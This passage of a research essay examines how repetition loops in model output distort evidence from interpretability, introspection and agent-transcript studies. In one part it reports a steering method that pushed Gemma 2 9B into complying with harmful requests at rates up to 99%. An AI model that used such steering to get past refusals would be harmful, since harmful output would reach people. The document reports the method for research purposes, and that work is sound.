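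In another experiment, they had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately bad answers to 20 general questions, and measured them with another model, Falcon3-10B.

| Type of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the tokens $w_t$ that actually come next:

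$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 1.25 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of 80%, compared with 9% for normal answers. Repetitive text has low perplexity because the model can copy the next token from an earlier pass, whereas incoherent text has high perplexity because the preceding words give little indication of what comes next. A study that equated low perplexity with good writing would therefore rank the repetitive answers first.

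Correlation dimension fell for all the bad answers, so it can flag bad text more consistently, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean the text is looping. It isn't obvious why incoherent answers have a low dimension, especially since Du and Tanaka-Ishii found values above 10 for text with its words shuffled. Perhaps GPT-4o's incoherent answers are more formulaic than randomly ordered words.

They also suggest that a low dimension can indicate hallucination. Seven models processed an encyclopedia article containing a long list of obscure scholars, and then had to complete the list. The five models with dimensions between 3.1 and 4.4 made up names, while the two at 6.7 and 8.5 recalled the right ones. Loops can't explain this difference, because every model processed the same article. But in text that a model has written, a loop would also lower the dimension, and a researcher could mistake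 the low value for a sign of hallucination.

The same problem could affect a test in which eight models continued a list of random names. The dimension of their output had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their scores on a writing benchmark. Du and Tanaka-Ishii present this as evidence that dimension reflects how well models write long, coherent text. If weaker models were more likely to start repeating names, loop rates might have predicted the benchmark scores nearly as well.

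### Sparse autoencoders

Lubana and colleagues' results on context were part of a critique of sparse autoencoders. They showed that the standard training objective implicitly treats the features $z_t$ at different tokens as independent:

$$P(z_1,\ldots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

The repetitions in a loop are far from independent. The autoencoder can still handle them, since it assigns nearly the same features to nearly the same state on every pass, but counting activations can mislead researchers. If a feature responds to the word "disgrace", Gemini's 86 repetitions would activate it 86 times, and a chart of the model's most frequent features would make the model look despairing.

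Newer methods look for features that persist. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly a hidden state still points in a feature's direction $\tau$ tokens after the feature was active. If $p_j^{(t)}$ is the strength of the state in the direction of feature $j$ at token $t$, its persistence is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}.$$

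$R_j(\tau)$ is 1 if the feature's signal is undiminished after a lag of $\tau$ and 0 if it has returned to its usual level. It decayed more slowly in natural documents than in sequences made of sentences from different documents, which suggests that some features carry information about the document as a whole. In a converged loop, $R_j(\tau)$ returns to about 1 at every multiple of the period, even for a feature that responds to a single word. A researcher who checked only one distant lag could mistake this recurrence for information the model had retained throughout.

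Luo and colleagues built persistence into their autoencoder by giving each feature a running state,

$$s_t = u_t + \lambda\,(s_{t-1} - u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the feature's activation at the current token and $\lambda$, which the autoencoder learns separately for each feature, determines how slowly the state fades. Suppose that a word in a five-token loop activates a slow feature at strength 10, and the other four words don't activate it at all. The running state will settle near 2 and stay there, just as it would if the whole text were mildly about that feature.

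*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly assumes that tokens from one sequence share high-level information, such as the writer's intent, while lower-level details change. This is sensible for ordinary text, but in a loop individual words recur as reliably as the topic, so whether a feature stays constant is a much poorer guide to whether it is high-level.

### Probes and steering directions

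Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on hidden states that it didn't see in training. Suppose a model loops in some runs, and a researcher pools the hidden states from all runs and randomly assigns 80% to training and the rest to testing. If a state occurs in five near-identical copies, a copy in the test set has a $1 - 0.2^4 = 99.8\%$ chance of having at least one of the other four in the training set. The copies come from the same run, so they usually have the same label. The probe can therefore succeed by recognizing the loop, even if the label is unrelated to anything the model represents.

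Linear probes, like more complicated ones, can usually fit any labels at all if there are fewer distinct states than dimensions, and the space often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Even a thousand tokens don't prevent this if they contain only 10 distinct states.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested whether training a model on wrong answers leaves a trace in its activations. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two versions of a model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still distinguish them almost perfectly. Some responses were so short or formulaic that their averaged hidden states were identical, and copies had ended up in both the training and the test data. Even after Zolfaghari kept all copies of a state on the same side of the split, the control's AUC remained at 0.99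 or above, because fine-tuning leaves a trace whatever the data. This case shows how leakage happens, but it doesn't show how much accuracy leakage adds.

Work outside language models gives a better idea of the size of the effect. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports that 17 of 128 widely used time-series datasets have at least one test series identical to a training series. In one dataset, 37% of the test series have such a copy. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found that removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points in four datasets with substantial leakage, and made no measurable difference in two with little or none. Adding duplicates to the training data didn't restore the accuracy, so the smaller training set didn't cause the loss. Loops could easily produce more duplication than this,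 since every token in a long loop has many copies.

Leakage can also make a probe look worse than it is. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one of which contradicted what the model knew. A random split often put one prompt in the training set and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set. At one layer, accuracy was 24%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When Yen kept both prompts of each pair in the same set, accuracy rose to 56%. Something similar could happen in a loop if the label changes partway through, for instance when a researcher labels each token by whether the model has already used half of its allotted length.

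Yen also tested how well random directions work as probes. On one comparison of 108 and 62 examples, most random directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so even an AUC of 0.9 meant little. Loops can make this worse. In the extreme case, where each class is a single-token loop, each class is practically one point, so nearly every direction gives an AUC of 0 or 1, and reversing the direction turns a 0 into a 1.

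Repetition can contaminate steering directions too, since researchers often calculate them as the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of texts. If 800 of a run's 1,000 tokens repeat a 10-token block, states from that block make up 80% of the run's average. Other properties can also contaminate a direction for repetition. In *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate amino acid sequences and found that repetition was closely linked to the quality of a protein's predicted structure. They therefore matched repetitive and non-repetitive sequences on structural quality before calculating the direction, so that it wouldn't mix the two.

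### The same repetition measured in two places

The position of a measurement can reverse the apparent effect of repetition. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, wrote a word up to 30 times and then measured the model's probability for the same word in two places. The "adjacent" probe measured it immediately after the repeated words. The "displaced" probe first added the beginning of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". (These probes are prompts, unlike the classifiers described above.)

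In the adjacent position, the word's probability rose with the number of copies and leveled off by about 20, as self-reinforcement would predict. In the displaced position, it rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability peaked at 22% after three copies and was down to 6.5% after 30. Wang tested the adjacent position in three models and the displaced one in 13, with about 200 nouns per model, and summarized the decline for each word $w$ as

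$$\text{drop}_w = \frac{\text{peak}_w - P_w(30)}{\text{peak}_w}.$$

The average drop from the peak to 30 copies ranged from 14% to 73%, and its confidence interval excluded zero in all 13 models. This is weaker evidence than usual because the peak is the highest of six measurements, including the one at 30 copies. The drop therefore can't be negative, and any irregularity in the curve can make it positive. The average curves are more convincing evidence because they turned downward before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. The curve for the other model, SmolLM2-1.7B, was highest at 30 copies.

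Wang attributes the effect to exact repetition of the target word. When Wang replaced the repeated word with 30 copies of "table", a random filler or nothing, the probability of the original word fell below 0.1%. This shows that the model needs to have seen the word, but not why 30 copies work less well than three. A closer test, reducing the copies to the number at which each model's average curve peaked, raised the probability in all four models Wang examined. The decline also persisted when the new sentence called for the repeated word instead of introducing a new word.

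A researcher testing whether repetition has made an idea more prominent in a model could therefore get opposite answers from the two positions. A high probability for "disgrace" inside a loop doesn't show that the model would be more likely to use the word in a new sentence. Wang's results cover only single words that the experimenter repeated in the prompt, so they may not apply to whole sentences or to loops that a model writes itself.

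Attention measurements can mislead in the same way. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of attention that the displaced position gave to the repeated words rose from 11% with three copies to 47% with 30. From five copies to 30, the average probability of the word fell by half. Attention to a repeated phrase can therefore grow while the phrase's influence on the answer shrinks, although Wang measured attention for only 10 words.

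## Do a model's words about its own states survive a check for repetition?

Dadfar found that "loop" words correlated with activation autocorrelation and concluded that a model's self-reports can track what it is computing. This claim is a good test case because the words and the activations come from the same very long outputs, where repetition could easily affect both. The evidence so far doesn't distinguish Dadfar's conclusion from the simpler explanation that some runs were more repetitive than others.

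### A thousand observations in one response

The prompt instructs the model to write 1,000 numbered "pulls" in a single response. In each pull, the model should examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", without answering it, and invent words for whatever it finds. By pull 1,000 it should settle on one final word, or give none. The prompt contains none of the words Dadfar later counted. A "deflationary" version adds a statement that the model is just statistical pattern-matching with no inner life.

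Dadfar made the runs long, between 3,000 and 30,000 tokens, in the hope that a model couldn't sustain its trained answer to questions about itself for 1,000 entries. The entries got shorter and sparser as the runs went on. Dadfar takes this as a sign that the trained habits had stopped shaping the text and that it now reflected the underlying processing. But we would also expect text to get shorter and more uniform when a model settles into a repeated format.

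Dadfar recorded the hidden state of every generated token at layer 5 of 80 in 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B without steering, then summarized each run with a few numbers, including the autocorrelation, norm and spectral measures discussed earlier. The count of words in the "loop" family ("loop", "recursive", "circular", "iteration" and "cyclical") correlated with autocorrelation at $r = 0.44$ ($p = 0.002$). The correlation was 0.38 without outliers and 0.36 when calculated on ranks.

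The word "loop" only loosely matches high autocorrelation, though the apparent match is part of this result's appeal. Dadfar describes the activations of successive tokens as more self-similar in these runs, but activations with similar norms can point in opposite directions, and lag-1 autocorrelation isn't a reliable sign of a cycle.

Qwen 2.5-32B showed the same kind of correlation with different words. Its use of "mirror" and "expand" words had correlations of 0.62 and 0.58 with low-frequency spectral power, and its use of "resonance" words had a correlation of 0.54 with the largest norm.

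### How repetition could produce the correlation

A numbered list is periodic whatever its topic, because every entry repeats a number, a full stop and often a heading in the same style. Layer 5 is also early in the network, where hidden states still depend heavily on the current token, so autocorrelation there may largely reflect the layout of the text.

The runs can't all have followed the format alike. If a run of 3,000 tokens contained 1,000 observations, each would average three tokens, including its number. The shorter runs must have skipped entries, merged them or stopped early. A run that kept the list going would have more words of every kind and a longer stretch of terse, uniform entries. The change from wordy paragraphs to terse entries could shift the average norm and so raise the autocorrelation, just as a move into a loop can. The word counts and the autocorrelation could therefore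 both rise without the model noticing anything about its own processing.

Getting stuck on a phrase could have the same effect. The average run contained 4.4 "loop" words, so a run that repeated a phrase containing "recursive" ten times would have more than twice the average.

As a control, Dadfar tested whether ten common words, such as "the" and "system", would also predict the metrics. The count of "pull" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, while the other nine stayed below 0.32. Dadfar sets "pull" aside as a word that tracks output dynamics by design, but that is very close to the rival explanation. "Pull", which labels the entries, predicts autocorrelation almost as well as "loop", which supposedly reflects the model's inner state. With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.44 correlation for "loop" runs from 0.18 to 0.64, so the data can't show that "loop" is the better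 predictor.

How strong would the confound have to be? If $x$ is the word count, $y$ the autocorrelation and $z$ the amount of repetition in a run, the correlation that remains after controlling for repetition is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If repetition correlated with both measures at 0.5, controlling for it would reduce Dadfar's correlation of 0.44 to 0.25, which is not statistically significant with 50 runs. Repetition would have to correlate with both at about 0.66 to account for Dadfar's result entirely. That is a fairly strong correlation, and some loops would lower the autocorrelation instead of raising it. Dadfar's result also survived the removal of outliers, so one or two badly stuck runs can't fully explain it.

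### Which runs did Dadfar exclude?

In one analysis, Dadfar tested whether steering makes the model write more introspective words. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model writes, and here the vector was the direction that separated the two uses of "glint". With the neutral prompt, 9 of the 50 steered runs fell into repetition loops of more than 10,000 characters. Dadfar excluded them from this analysis because counting introspective words in repetitive output is "tautological: the looping itself inflates the count". In the remaining runs, steering raised the rate of introspective words from 13.8 to 16.6 per 1,000 characters. The standardized effect was 0.62 without the nine looping runs and 0.65 with them, so the result hardly depends on them.

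The reasoning is sound, and it also applies to the correlations, which rest on counts of introspective words too. Yet Dadfar reports no exclusions from the 50 runs behind the 0.44 correlation and doesn't say how many of them looped. Loops were probably less common without steering, so few of these runs may have looped. If none did, exact repetition can't explain the correlation, although the numbered format still might. Dadfar also mentions loops in steered runs with the deflationary prompt, but reports no exclusions from that half of the steering test. The threshold for exclusion is also generous, since a loop of 9,000 characters would have stayed in.

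The same gap affects a second finding. Across 70 pairs of steered and unsteered runs, the change in "shimmer" words had a correlation of 0.36 with the change in the variability of the norms. Pairing controls for stable differences between runs, but not for any loops that steering causes, which would change both quantities within a pair. Here too, the correlation doesn't depend on a few extreme runs, since it rose to 0.43 without outliers.

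Length is the other obvious confound, and Dadfar deliberately left it uncorrected in the "loop" analysis. Dadfar argues that a model that examines itself more deeply writes more text and more introspective words, so correcting for length would remove part of the effect under study. This would be right if depth of self-examination were the main reason runs differ in length. But runs also get longer when the model falls into a loop or simply carries on with the list. Dadfar measured introspective words per 1,000 characters in the steering test but used raw totals in the correlations. Reporting the correlations both ways would have shown how much they depend on this choice.

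### What does the descriptive control rule out?

Dadfar's main defense is a set of 25 texts about things that loop: roller coasters, knitting, music production, feedback systems and highway interchanges. They averaged 39 "loop" words, about nine times as many as the introspective runs. The correlation between the number of "loop" words in these texts and autocorrelation was 0.05.

This is good evidence against one simple explanation, that the word itself produces the effect wherever it appears, for example because its tokens have unusual norms. The same kind of control revealed a case like that with "surge" words. Their correlation with the largest norm was 0.44 in the introspective runs but 0.60 in descriptive texts about ocean waves and financial markets, so Dadfar stopped treating that correlation as a sign of introspection.

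The control is much less informative about repetition because it changes the format along with the topic. Dadfar's published example is from an essay about roller coasters, written in ordinary prose rather than as a thousand numbered entries. If the format caused the correlation, we would also expect it to vanish in the control.

Dadfar also argues that length can't explain the correlation, because the descriptive texts were longer and showed none. But length can produce a correlation only among texts that differ in length. If the 25 descriptive essays were all about equally long, length couldn't have produced a correlation among them, even if it produced a strong one among runs of 3,000 to 30,000 tokens.

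The control is also small. With 25 texts, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from −0.35 to 0.44, and the test would have missed a true correlation of 0.44 about 40% of the time. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations, which is the relevant comparison, gives $p = 0.10$. The evidence is better for Qwen, where the correlations for "mirror" and "expand" dropped to −0.09 and −0.14 in descriptive texts. Both differences have $p$-values of about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation for them, but a difference in format could still explain them.

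### What would decide between the two readings?

The most useful experiment would keep the numbered list and change the topic. Dadfar came close to this in an earlier part of the study, where a model had to write 1,500 numbered pulls about a forest at dawn and used no introspective words. This shows that the format alone doesn't produce the vocabulary. But that part of the study used commercial models whose activations Dadfar couldn't record, and "loop" is an unlikely word in a description of a forest anyway.

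One test would be to ask Llama for 1,000 numbered observations about a roller coaster. If "loop" words again correlated with autocorrelation at about 0.4, the format would be the likely cause, because the model would be describing a roller coaster rather than its own states. If the correlation were near zero, Dadfar's reading would become much more plausible. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.44 from one of 0.05 with 80% power would take about 91 runs in each condition.

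Another test requires no new runs, because Dadfar published the data from the 50 baseline runs and scripts for generating token-level traces. An analyst could cut each run at its first repeated passage and recalculate both numbers from the text before it. If a correlation remained, it couldn't be due to loops.

Dadfar proposes a different follow-up, checking whether autocorrelation is higher in the parts of a run where "loop" appears. This would control for differences between runs, such as total length, but not for repetition, because a stretch in which the model is stuck on "recursive loop" is full of "loop" words and also has unusual autocorrelation. To rule out repetition, the test would have to rely on each word's first appearance in a run.

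At least one attempt to replicate the finding has failed. *Replication Data* (2026), a public collection of data and code, reports that the correspondence between words and activations did not hold after correcting for length or when tested on other models. It reproduced limit cycles (in which a process settles into a repeating path) and a narrower vocabulary, but attributes both to long outputs in general.

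Some of these results count more against Dadfar than others. If length is part of the effect, the effect should weaken after a correction for length. Dadfar also found different pairs of words and metrics in Llama and Qwen, so it is not very surprising that a pair fails to carry over to a third model. The cycles and the shrinking vocabulary matter more. If long outputs show them on any topic, the conditions that the rival explanation requires are present, and those who favor the introspective reading need to show that it explains something further.

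### Repetitive text that counts as success

Loops are an even bigger problem in steering experiments, because strong steering often causes them and the usual measures of success may not detect them. In Dadfar's first test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using the deflationary prompt, a single run without steering contained 6 introspective words and a single run with steering contained 952. Across 200 later runs, steering raised the rate of such words from 11.2 to 14.1 per 1,000 characters, an increase of about a quarter. At the higher rate, an output would need about 68,000 characters to contain 952 of them, so much of the jump in the first test may reflect a very long output.

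*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that steered Gemma 2 9B toward complying with 100 harmful requests. A second model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The standard method succeeded 90% of the time, and two variants that transformed the hidden states with different mathematical functions reached 95% and 99%. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that these variants often produced corrupted text, such as words or phrases repeating near the end of the response. The judge wasn't necessarily wrong, since a response can comply with a harmful request and then become corrupted. But choosing the method with the highest score would have meant choosing the one that most damaged the model's writing.

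The automatic checks in common use miss many repetition loops. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a detector that flags a response only if it has fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or the same character at least 21 times in a row, so it misses responses that repeat whole phrases.

They therefore added two measures. The first was lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. They compared this with the diversity of unsteered text on the same prompts. The second was whether a response was intact, meaning that its diversity was at least 0.6 and no five-word sequence occurred twice. The table shows four of their experiments, each of which amplified or suppressed features from a sparse autoencoder.

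| Model and intervention | Flagged by the detector | Diversity relative to unsteered text | Intact responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one feature amplified, questions about the model | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three features amplified, practical tasks | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, one feature suppressed, open-ended questions | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one feature amplified, practical tasks | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

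The single Qwen feature is especially relevant to self-reports because it was most active when the model disclaimed having thoughts or feelings. Amplifying it reduced these disclaimers from 88% to 34% of responses and raised the model's use of introspective words from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words. But most of the responses recycled their phrases, with lines like "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications" starting over almost at once. Someone who counted only the introspective words would miss this repetition and conclude that the steering had made the model more contemplative.

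Steering can also change how a model talks about itself without making its text repetitive. In Gemma, suppressing a similar feature replaced "as a large language model" with a collective "we", and the responses were about as varied as before, so the change was real, at least as a change in style. Each experiment needs its own check for repetition, because finding it in one model is weak evidence about another.

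Diversity can't replace the ordinary detector either. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features very strongly, diversity stayed at 95% of its usual level while the detector flagged 31% of responses. Diversity also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. This hardly matters in the steering experiments, which capped responses at 256 tokens, but comparing Dadfar's runs would require stretches of equal length.

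Another popular check measures how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model, on the assumption that nonsense will be improbable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen built this into an automatic search for features whose steering changes a model's style without damaging its text. After 12,000 generations with 50 features, the search had found one candidate. Its responses were strings of single words and commas, such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", which the detector passed because no word came twice in a row. These strings were quite predictable under the unsteered model. The contemplative responses were far less predictable, and the search rejected them. Most of those were repetitive too, so neither high nor low predictability seems to be a reliable sign of whether text is damaged.

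The researchers then had language models examine the ten most strongly altered sets of responses that had passed a stricter detector. Labelers who didn't know which texts came from a steered model described the steered set as looping or repetitive in eight of the ten pairs. Models can evidently spot this kind of damage when asked about a text's coherence. When asked instead to name the concept behind the contemplative feature, two labelers gave the same answer for the steered responses, "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The label is accurate enough, but readers couldn't tell from it that such responses mostly repeat themselves. No human raters checked the coherence measures, so the exact percentages of intact text depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by inspection.

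### Can a model detect an injected thought?

Concept injection tests introspection more directly. Researchers steer a model toward a concept, such as bread, and ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. They know what they injected, so they can score the answer. The post *Introspection or entropy?* discusses the criterion that matters most for repetition, internality, which requires the model's internal state to influence its report directly rather than through text it has already written. If steering makes a model write "bread, bread, bread", the model could correctly report a thought about bread by reading its own output, as anyone else could.

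Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Llama gave almost no coherent answers at the highest steering strength they tried, and Qwen's coherence collapsed when they steered strongly in late layers. Another model graded every response, and its "garbled" category included excessive repetition. The researchers excluded garbled, off-topic and hallucinated responses from their detection rates.

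Among the remaining responses, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither model claimed to detect anything in the control trials without an injection, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. Qwen got it right in at most 14% of trials and Llama in at most 13%, even though the grader accepted related words. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

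Leaving out the garbled responses was sensible, since they can't answer the question, but the rates therefore describe a selected group. If 40% of responses are coherent and half of those claim detection, the rate over all trials could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on what the model would have said in the other trials had its text been coherent. The researchers kept strengths at which as few as 5% of responses at some layer were coherent, or about 41 of 821, and rates from such settings are unreliable. However, Qwen's best results came from layer 30, in the range where its answers were mostly coherent.

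The timing of the answers gives a better reason to think that loops don't explain these results. Lederman and Mahowald looked closely at 2,915 responses and found that the claim of detection often came with the first word, before the model had any output to repeat or read back. They also tried steering only while the model read the prompt and switching it off before the answer. The detection rate barely changed, but when they had steered the middle or late layers, the model mentioned the injected concept much less often. So steering during the answer helps the model name the concept, probably by making it more likely to write the word, but has little effect on whether the model claims that something is there.

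They also put the concept word into the conversation as though the model had just said it. Without steering, neither model then claimed to detect an injection, so an out-of-place word in the text isn't enough to trigger the claim. These results don't settle whether the claims amount to introspection, and the finding is disputed. The post *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result for the same Llama model under a stricter criterion. Its author suspects that the ability depends on how Anthropic trains the character its Claude models play, since the original experiments used Claude. The scoring could also explain some of the disagreement, since Llama rarely named the right concept even with a lenient grader.

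### A tendency to answer "yes"

Steering a model with concept injection may also make it more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. This bias can look like the problem with repetition, but it needs different controls. It can affect coherent one-word answers, so discarding repetitive responses doesn't remove it.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, demonstrated the bias in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the scores of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, before the model had written anything. For 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, they measured how far the injection shifted the balance toward "Yes" on a question about an injected thought and on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost equal and correlated at 0.999, so the apparent detection in this model was entirely a general shift toward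 "Yes".

The larger models did better on such questions but still had the problem. Lederman and Mahowald found that steering rarely changed the answers to plain factual questions. But when they asked the steered model whether a different model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than it made either of those claims, which is the main evidence that its detection claims reflect more than bias.

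Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They moved the injection through all five positions so that a preference for any number would cancel out. Guessing would give 20%. Llama 8B reached about 88% at its best combination of layer and strength, while a version with one billion parameters never beat guessing. Picking the best of many settings overstates a model's ability, and in a harder version with ten sentences, Llama 8B averaged only 17% across all settings, where guessing would give 10%. But the answer is a single token, read before the model can repeat anything, so neither a bias toward "yes" nor a loop in the output can explain the 88% score.

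## What do loops do to the evidence in long agent transcripts?

An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of steps, each with a tool call, its result and often some text about what to do next. Researchers search these transcripts for signs of planning, persistent goals or distress. A loop can make a single bad decision look like a lot of such evidence, because the agent repeats the decision until the run ends.

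### Action loops and summarized history

Chen and colleagues use "looping action" to mean each repeated call in an action loop. They ignore differences in spacing and argument order between calls but require the observations to match exactly. Their loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

The main tests used CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that an agent solves through tool calls, with at most 30 turns per problem. Qwen3-8B looped on 29.0% of 300 problems when its full history stayed in context. Long histories often don't fit in a model's context, so developers have the model replace older steps with a summary. When Qwen3-8B summarized whenever its history passed 4,096 tokens, keeping only the task and the six latest messages word for word, it looped on 57.3% of problems. With a 2,048-token limit, it looped on 64.7%.

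Summarizing mainly added exact repeats. Looping actions rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions, while looser kinds of repetition, such as the same call with slightly different arguments, changed little or became less common.

An agent may repeat a call because it no longer has a record of making it. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories that ended just before the agent chose its next action and made two versions of each, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without them. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The versions were otherwise identical, so this is strong evidence that a missing record can cause a repeat.

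Literal copying would also predict the opposite. Under self-reinforcement, a sentence in the context makes another copy of it more likely, but here the earlier call made a repeat much less likely. The record seems to work as information that the job is done. In a further test, the researchers returned to 150 points at which the agent had looped. When the context included only a statement that the agent had proposed the call, the agent made the call 74% of the time, the same rate as before it had ever run the call. Adding a statement of the result lowered the rate to 29%, and the actual record lowered it to 16.5%.

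The agent also looped with its full history, so missing records can't explain every loop. With summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. Summaries designed to list past actions hardly reduced looping, and the agent looped most often, in 62.7% of runs, when it had a ledger of everything it had tried. Copying might contribute to these loops. The record of a call made a repeat less likely, but this effect was strongest right after the call and weaker once more history had built up. The experiments don't show what happens after ten copies of the same call, when self-reinforcement could outweigh the information that the job is done.

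### Do loops cause failure?

Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of its looping runs and 68% of its other runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% and 12%, respectively. Hard problems could cause both the loops and the failures, so these gaps don't show that loops cause failures.

Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, gives some evidence on this. It pairs each looping action with the first later action in the same run that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer the loop-breaking action in the context where it looped. It doesn't use information about whether the run succeeded. The table shows each model before and after training, with summaries at 4,096 tokens.

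| Model | Loop rate | Success | Steps per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

If loops caused the whole gap in failure rates, removing them from 51% of Qwen3-8B's runs should have raised success by 51% of 17 points, or about 9 points. Success rose by only 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, whose gap was 23 points, the predicted increase was 7.1 points and the actual increase was 7.2. These results suggest, but do not establish, that loops cause failure in the larger model and only mark it in the smaller one.

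Two other results from the same work count against this. Training Qwen3-14B on pairs from Qwen3-8B's runs instead of its own reduced its loop rate even further, to 9.3%, but its success rate was 44.3%, slightly below where it started. Removing loops evidently isn't enough to produce the gain. It isn't necessary either, since training Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other kinds of task raised its success rate to 31.3% while it still looped on 55.3% of problems. With 300 problems, each success rate has a standard error of nearly three points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

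DeLoop also changes behavior other than looping. At 250 points where the untrained Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained version submitted a final answer 24% of the time, up from 3.6%. It was no more likely than before to take the action that had originally broken the loop. With a higher learning rate, the model looped on only 0.7% of problems because it averaged 1.6 steps. But shorter runs don't explain all of DeLoop's effect, since the loop rate also fell from 69% to 29% among runs of 11 to 20 steps.

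In a simpler intervention, the researchers left the model unchanged and had the software refuse any repeated call, returning the earlier result with a warning. Only 5.7% of runs then executed a looping action, but success stayed at 25.3%, and the agent still proposed repeated calls in 71% of tasks, as often as before. A transcript that lists only executed calls would make it look as if the agent had mostly stopped looping. Each refused call still uses one of the 30 turns, so loops could still cause some failures by using them up. For Qwen3-8B, though, the evidence suggests that most looping runs would have failed anyway.

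### Fewer loops with noisier observations

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, reduced looping by giving an agent false information. The agent had 20 moves to free a particular part of a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another. OpenAI's o1, controlling a robot arm, solved 80% of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the puzzle. It reached that rate within 11 moves with ordinary images and within 15 with the exact description, although it often misread the images.

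A simulation tested whether the misreadings had helped by giving GPT-4o a false report of each move's outcome with a fixed probability. Success rose from 23% with accurate reports to about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, then fell with more noise. About 80% of trials with accurate reports contained an action loop, and the share was roughly a quarter lower at the best noise level. The correlation between loops and success was −0.69.

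Zenkri and Brock set the noise level themselves, so the noise probably improved success, though they ran only 30 trials per level. It is much less certain that reducing loops caused the improvement. They counted a loop whenever any sequence of three or more moves occurred twice in a trial, regardless of what the agent observed. A trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so successful trials tend to be shorter and have fewer chances for a repeat. An agent that chose among the four parts at random would repeat some three-move sequence in roughly three-quarters of 20-move trials, but in fewer than a fifth of 10-move trials. Success could therefore have reduced the loops, rather than fewer loops leading to success, and the 80% loop rate with accurate reports is hardly higher than chance.

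Under the definition of a loop that Chen and colleagues use, noise would automatically lower the loop rate, because a repeated move with a falsified outcome returns a new observation and so does not count as a loop.

### How a loop dominates an average

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much despair ten agent runs contain. Nine of them have 10 ordinary steps of 200 tokens each. The tenth starts the same way, then writes the same 40-token despairing message 100 times. The answer depends on whether the researcher counts runs, steps or tokens.

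| Unit | Calculation | Share with despair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4,000 of 24,000 | 17% |
| Steps | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Steps, with the loop counted once | 1 of 101 | 1% |
| Runs | 1 of 10 | 10% |

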